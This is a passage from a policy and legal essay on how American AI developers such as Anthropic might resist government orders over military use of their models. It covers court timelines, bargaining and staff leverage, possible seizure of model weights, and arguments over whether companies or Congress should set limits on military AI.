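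Manus did well out of this as a business. *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a report in The Information that its annualised revenue had grown from $100 million at the time of Meta's purchase to about $500 million by June. But its attempt to escape the Chinese government's control failed, even though it had unusually little to move. Manus runs on Western models instead of training its own, so it had no weights or large data centers to bring out of China. The government's power over the founders was enough to stop it.

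American officials have less power to do this, because they normally need a criminal case or some other legal ground to stop a citizen from travelling, and an American could challenge a travel ban in court. But they have a much stronger claim over the property of the leading American developers than China had over that of Manus, since those developers' data centers, weights and most of their researchers are in the United States.

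An American developer can leave a market more easily than it can leave the country. Anthropic ended up outside the military market while keeping its other customers. This works when the government is willing to let the supplier leave.

### Litigation: how fast the courts move

Anthropic's two cases are the best evidence of how quickly an AI developer can get a ruling. In San Francisco it won an injunction 17 days after filing and a final judgment after 171. In Washington the judges took 28 days to refuse its request for a suspension and 200 days from the first filing to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule. New models come out every few months, so a developer that has to supply its model while it waits may not win until the military has moved on to a newer one.

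The early ruling therefore matters more than the final one, and judges are most cautious about national security at that stage. Judge Lin deferred less to the government than the judges in Washington did, partly because the government's account of how Claude works was wrong. An order would be harder to beat in court if officials drafted it carefully and said nothing about the company's politics.

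Developers have fewer grounds to challenge some government powers in court. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the ordinary review of agency actions, so a company that receives a letter like the one in June has to argue mainly that the order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. Anthropic complied with the June order within hours.

Rozenshtein's analysis of the Defense Production Act suggests that a developer has better arguments against a demand to change its model than against a demand to change its contract. Officials would also have trouble specifying the retrained model they wanted. They could list the requests it should stop refusing, but as jhallard points out, nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its other abilities, so neither side could say in advance what would count as a properly retrained model.

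This gives developers a legal reason to put their most important limits into training as well as into the contract. The drawback is the D.C. Circuit's view of such limits, though that ruling poses less risk to a developer with no federal customers.

### Bargaining: what the government would lose

Hegseth admired Claude but had other vendors, which left Anthropic with some bargaining power but not much. According to jhallard, three or four American companies compete for the lead, and their rankings change within weeks. Few agencies will depend on any one of them for long.

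AI developers would be in a stronger position if they all refused the same use. But competitors who agree on terms of sale risk an antitrust suit, and the Defense Production Act exempts only agreements that the government has approved. Each company could still refuse on its own, but the joint effect would be lost if one company accepted, and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's wording before Anthropic's deadline.

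The people who build the models may be a developer's best source of leverage. A court can order a company to act, but it can't make a researcher stay, because the Constitution forbids forced labor. Researchers are scarce, many are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a developer to retrain a model. A few senior people leave, others stop working late, and the company falls behind in everything it does, so the government ends up controlling a developer that is no longer among the best.

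This is a thought experiment by someone whose former colleagues would benefit if officials believed it. Some real evidence comes from November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board took him back within five days. But the employees were bargaining with their own directors and had another employer waiting. If they were resisting a government order instead, the government could send Microsoft the same order.

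In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let its contract end, and the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors. Staff who quit can end their employer's help to the government, but the work may continue elsewhere, especially if some of them join a rival that accepts the government's terms.

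The government can also pressure a developer's staff. Many researchers at the leading developers hold work visas, and officials could speed up renewals for some companies and slow them for others. They could also require security clearances, which would exclude many foreign researchers. The June order showed that officials could cut off a company's foreign employees from its newest models overnight.

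Staff leverage may also shrink as developers automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, jhallard argues, but one run by 15 executives who oversee automated research starts to look like a defense contractor. Officials know how to deal with executives, who care about board seats and personal liability. A patient government could wait until the researchers matter less. Every leading developer is trying to automate its research, though jhallard does not claim to know how far this will go.

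Companies that support an AI developer in public may act differently in private. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington. But Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June order, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The article suggests that cloud providers may become something like regulators, since developers need them to train and run their models. Amazon may have had good reason to report a security problem, but a developer that plans to resist the government should not assume that its suppliers will resist too.

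Public opinion has helped companies when people could see the effects of a government's actions. Brazilians lost access to WhatsApp, and Americans saw soldiers carry Sewell Avery out of his office. A dispute over military contract terms affects few people directly, and the government can classify much of what it does with a model, so the developer would have to persuade people about uses they will never see. An order that cut off a popular chatbot would affect many people directly, which is one reason officials might prefer to make a demand privately.

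Some developers have tried to use their corporate structure to bind themselves in advance. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint most of its directors. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's business. Both businesses are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors weigh a stated mission against profit. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

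If a board turns down money, these structures protect it from shareholders who wanted it to accept. They may also persuade officials that a refusal is serious, because the chief executive cannot easily bargain the principle away. But a company's charter does not excuse it from obeying a valid order, and companies can change their promises. After Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped the pledge in 2025. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can alter the trust without the trustees' consent.

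The government can get around such structures when a developer needs money. In jhallard's scenario, the dispute itself frightens investors and customers, the developer struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered, and the government offers loan guarantees in return for board seats, without having to seize anything. A developer with steady profits and modest debts could hold out much longer than one that needs to raise money every year.

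### A hypothetical order to supply a model within 30 days

Suppose the president orders an American developer to supply its newest public model to the military within 30 days. The order relies on the Defense Production Act and cancels the developer's restrictions on using the model for domestic surveillance and for weapons that fire without human approval. Rivals sell models that are almost as good.

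The developer would probably sue at once. If it filed in the first week and the court moved as fast as the San Francisco court did, it would have an early ruling several days before the deadline. At the Washington court's pace, the ruling would come after the deadline. A judge might also ask why the government needs this company when others would sell it something similar. That is a fair question about necessity, but the statute doesn't clearly require the government to answer it. If the developer lost, its executives would have to supply the model or risk prosecution.

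Even then, the military would receive the ordinary model, whose trained-in refusals might stop it from sorting intercepted emails or choosing targets. Officials could complain that the developer had not filled the order, and the developer could answer that this is the model it sells. The government would then need a second order requiring the developer to retrain the model, and its legal case for that order would be weaker.

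Shutting down the model for everyone would be a mistake. The developer would still have the weights and could comply, so the order would still bind it, and its other customers would lose the model. Moving abroad in 30 days is impossible for a company of this kind, and trying would probably bring an export control letter and make officials more suspicious.

The remaining strategy is bargaining, which could continue throughout the 30 days. The developer could offer to help the military switch to a rival, as Amodei did, or propose a written definition of surveillance that covers practices current law allows. Officials would have a reason to settle because they might lose the lawsuit, and the prospect of resignations might give them another. The most likely result is a contract with softer limits, similar to OpenAI's, or a decision by the military to buy from another company.

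Officials could instead arrive with a warrant, after Congress has passed a law that lets the government take a copy of the developer's weights and pay for it. This is further from current policy, though according to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence.

| Strategy | Order to supply the model | Seizure of the weights |
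|---|---|---|
| Design | Helps until the government orders retraining | Fails |
| Shutdown | Fails | Fails |
| Exit | Fails | Fails, unless another country already controls the only copies |
| Litigation | Helps if a judge acts before the deadline | Can stop it beforehand; afterwards mostly affects the price |
| Bargaining | Helps most | Helps only with later models |

Designing a model to refuse certain uses does not protect it from seizure, because the government no longer needs the developer's cooperation. Its own staff or a contractor could train the refusals away, and the usage restrictions would not bind the government as an owner that never signed them. The developer could still challenge the law itself in court. But if the court refused to block the seizure on the first day, it could do little later except order the government to pay more, since a judge could not be sure that the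 government had returned every copy.

A developer whose model was seized would keep its staff and its plans for the next one. Officials could use their copy without that staff, since running a model takes far fewer skilled people than creating one, but they would need the staff or a rival's researchers to keep up. jhallard estimates that a captured model stops being among the best within a few months. A government that wanted the strongest possible model for cyberwarfare would then have to come back and negotiate.

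The loss of quality might matter much less for the two uses that Anthropic refused. Sorting through millions of private messages may not require the newest model, and a year-old copy with its refusals removed could do the work for a long time.

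## Whether a private developer should be able to refuse the state

Both sides of the Anthropic dispute claimed to be defending democracy. Amodei said that some uses of AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, called the company's position "undemocratic" because it added rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Lawfare.

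Hardly anyone in this debate denies that a company may decline to sell to the military. Thayer, who took the Pentagon's side, accepts it. People disagree about whether a company that sells to the military may rule out some lawful uses, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on such limits.

### The case for letting companies refuse

The simplest argument starts from conscience:

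1. Nobody should have to build something they sincerely believe will do serious harm.
2. A government that wants it can buy from someone else or ask the legislature for a law.
3. So a company may decline, and officials may not punish it for declining.

The free-speech group FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the libertarian Cato Institute and others made this a First Amendment argument in *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026). They told Judge Lin that Anthropic expresses its values through the limits it builds into Claude, so the government can't remove those limits, just as it can't make a newspaper print an article. One of their examples is a safeguard that might stop officials from using Claude to find social media posts critical of the government and unmask their anonymous authors. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) noted that Lin ruled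 for Anthropic without deciding whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech.

The speech argument may apply too broadly. If training a model is speech, a law that made every developer train its models to refuse help with biological weapons would also compel speech. FIRE et al. cite a law review article that raises this possibility for laws requiring companies to train models on set principles. Anyone who wants the government to regulate AI, as Anthropic does, should be uneasy about relying on the speech argument. The argument from conscience avoids that problem but is hard to apply to a company, which is not a person. Still, particular engineers would have to carry out an order to retrain a model, and they do have consciences.

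Civil-liberties groups also value refusal because it can bring demands into the open. People under secret surveillance rarely find out, so they rarely sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs could not show that the government was going to intercept their messages. A company knows when it receives a demand, and its refusal may be the only way a judge hears of it. In a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology told the appeals court in Washington that existing law is a poor substitute for company refusals, because agencies can buy data instead of getting a warrant and existing protections are hard to enforce.

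This argument fits Yahoo in 2007 better than Anthropic in 2026. Yahoo knew about a secret programme and forced the government to defend it before judges. Anthropic objected to a contract clause, and because it couldn't see the military's prompts, it would not have known if officials had misused Claude. Its refusal still drew attention to how much surveillance is legal. But most companies comply quietly, and EFF itself complains that Congress has left Americans' privacy to "the whims of private companies".

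Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about concentrated state power. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that once the government owns all or part of AI companies, officials will decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches survive. He thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows that it endangers speech as well as innovation, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), treats Trump's interest in shares as a demand for a cut in return for leaving the companies alone.

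Private control of AI is also concentrated, in a handful of companies. Thierer answers that these companies compete, which is true for now. His argument is much stronger against a government takeover than against a contract term, because a government that buys software without usage restrictions does not own or direct the company that made it. The brief from TechNet and its partner trade associations in Washington has a similar limit. It addressed the risks that the supply chain designation posed to federal procurement, but a government could agree that punishing suppliers is bad for procurement and still refuse to buy on their terms.

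### The case against

The main argument on the other side is about elections:

1. In a democracy, the people who decide how the military acts should answer to voters.
2. A chief executive does not answer to voters.
3. So a chief executive should not decide which lawful things the military may do.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. Alan Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon's threats extreme but accepts the principle behind Luckey's question. He writes in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then say which missions it could fly. Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, told the appeals court that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg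 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

"Veto" overstates what Anthropic could do, because the military can use another model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The term would be fairer if every leading developer imposed the same limits, or if the military could not replace Claude quickly.

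Luckey also has a practical objection, which is harder to answer. Words like "autonomous" and "defensive" are vague, and somebody has to decide what they mean during an operation. If the supplier decides, it has real power at a critical moment. A contract could reduce the problem by leaving the decision to the commander and letting the supplier end the relationship later, with notice. But then the supplier's limits would have little effect during the operation.

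The government also complained that Anthropic might secretly build its own morality into Claude. This is a weak objection to the two restrictions, because they were in the contract. It is a stronger objection to limits trained into a model, because even the developer can't list everything the model will refuse.

Rozenshtein has a good test of whether people's views on this depend on who is in power. He imagines an administration in 2029 whose AI supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, and says the president should be able to drop xAI. Most of Anthropic's supporters would presumably agree. If so, to be consistent they should accept that Hegseth can drop Anthropic too, though not that he can tell every defense contractor to stop doing business with it.

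A third objection uses the developers' own warnings against them:

1. AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, as some of its makers say.
2. No government would let a private company own such weapons and set the terms of their use.
3. So the government must control the companies that make AI.

In January 2026 Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, takes the comparison literally. He concludes that if AI develops as Amodei predicts, either Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. Thompson does not want that, and he says current models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the military.

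Some on the left reach a similar conclusion because they distrust the companies' owners. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". He cites a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies.

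Thompson says his argument does not depend on believing in democracy, which limits what it can prove. He predicts what a powerful state will do to a company that threatens it, but he doesn't show that the state would be right. His nuclear comparison also supports a conclusion he doesn't draw. After the Second World War, Congress put nuclear technology under public control through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the job to a civilian commission instead of the army. If AI is like nuclear weapons, that is a reason for legislation, and a poor reason for a defense secretary to issue an ultimatum over a contract.

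Taking over companies because their executives warn of danger would also discourage such warnings. And Ackerman's remedy of state ownership would give the models to the same government that wanted fewer limits on using them.

### The case for Congress

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should settle these questions, rather than a company or a department. Anthropic's refusal cannot constrain the government, which can switch suppliers, and a department's policy can change with the next secretary. Only a statute binds every supplier and whoever holds office. He suggests that Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public gets to know.

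*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Michael also treated Congress as the proper authority when he complained about rules that go beyond what it has passed. But Congress had passed very little. The standard for autonomous weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from a Pentagon directive and has no clear definition.

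Congress started to do more in 2026. The table lists the texts most directly relevant to the dispute, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) and Vincent describe them.

| Text | What it would do | Exception or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, from monitoring people in the US, and from using lethal force without human judgment | The defense secretary could waive the ban on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances |
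| Senate committee's annual defense bill | Ban much the same uses, with no waiver | Covers only certain kinds of domestic surveillance |
| House's annual defense bill | Make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons and collect reports of AI failures | Lists topics and leaves the Pentagon to write the rules |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Make AI contractors with deals of $100 million or more report who can access their model weights, and report security incidents within 72 hours | Concerns the suppliers' security and their models' behavior, not what the military may do |

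The Senate text is looser than Anthropic's two limits, but close enough to make it harder to call them the eccentric views of one company. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and included protections against domestic surveillance that are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The House had passed its version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing it with the Senate committee's text. The two chambers must then agree on one bill, which they usually vote on in December or January.

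Neither Anthropic's limits nor the proposed bans cover software that recommends targets to people. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn statement that xAI's Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. Four organisations told the San Francisco court, in a brief that backed neither side, that Anthropic's "red line" on fully autonomous weapons does not address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI (Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026)). A company will tend to limit the uses that worry its own leaders. A legislature can also hear from other people, though legislators have so far proposed nearly the same limits as Anthropic.

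Congress may also choose to permit surveillance rather than limit it. It passed the law that Yahoo fought in 2007, and a year later it gave the telephone companies immunity for helping the NSA. If Congress expressly allowed AI surveillance of Americans, that would settle most of the argument about who should decide what the government may do, but not whether Anthropic had to help. Until Congress acts, a supplier's published limits are among the few that exist, which is a reason to tolerate them as a stopgap.

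### Whether the encryption cases support the same conclusion

Rozenshtein argues that in both kinds of dispute, private companies should not constrain the government "through product design". EFF takes the opposite view just as consistently, arguing that officials may not coerce a private company into rewriting its code. If either is right, Apple's refusal in 2016 and Anthropic's in 2026 should be judged the same way.

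The comparison holds for compelled work, because an order to retrain Claude would closely resemble the order to write GovtOS. In both disputes, officials also turned to a broad old statute instead of asking Congress for a new one.

The comparison with Apple is much less convincing for usage restrictions. Apple protected its customers from the state, after selling them phones it advertised as secure. Anthropic restricted the state, its own customer, for the benefit of people who had no contract with the company. Encryption also works the same way whatever people use it for, while Anthropic judged which uses were acceptable. That judgment is closer to a political decision, so it is fair to ask what right the company has to make it.

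In another respect, Anthropic's refusal is easier to defend than strong encryption. Encryption can stop the police from carrying out a warrant that a judge has approved for one suspect, and they may have no other way to get the evidence. Anthropic withheld a tool that the government could get elsewhere, and did not block any particular search. Its surveillance limit also protects the public's privacy, as encryption protects the privacy of Apple's customers.

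Drug makers offer a better comparison for the limit on autonomous weapons, which has little to do with privacy. Judge Orenstein also used the comparison in the Brooklyn iPhone case. In 2016 Pfizer tightened its distribution rules to keep its products out of lethal injections, a lawful use by elected state governments. Critics say such restrictions obstruct a punishment voters have chosen, but Pfizer decided only what it would supply itself. The states kept the death penalty and looked for other drugs and methods, and in 2024 Alabama carried out an execution with nitrogen gas.
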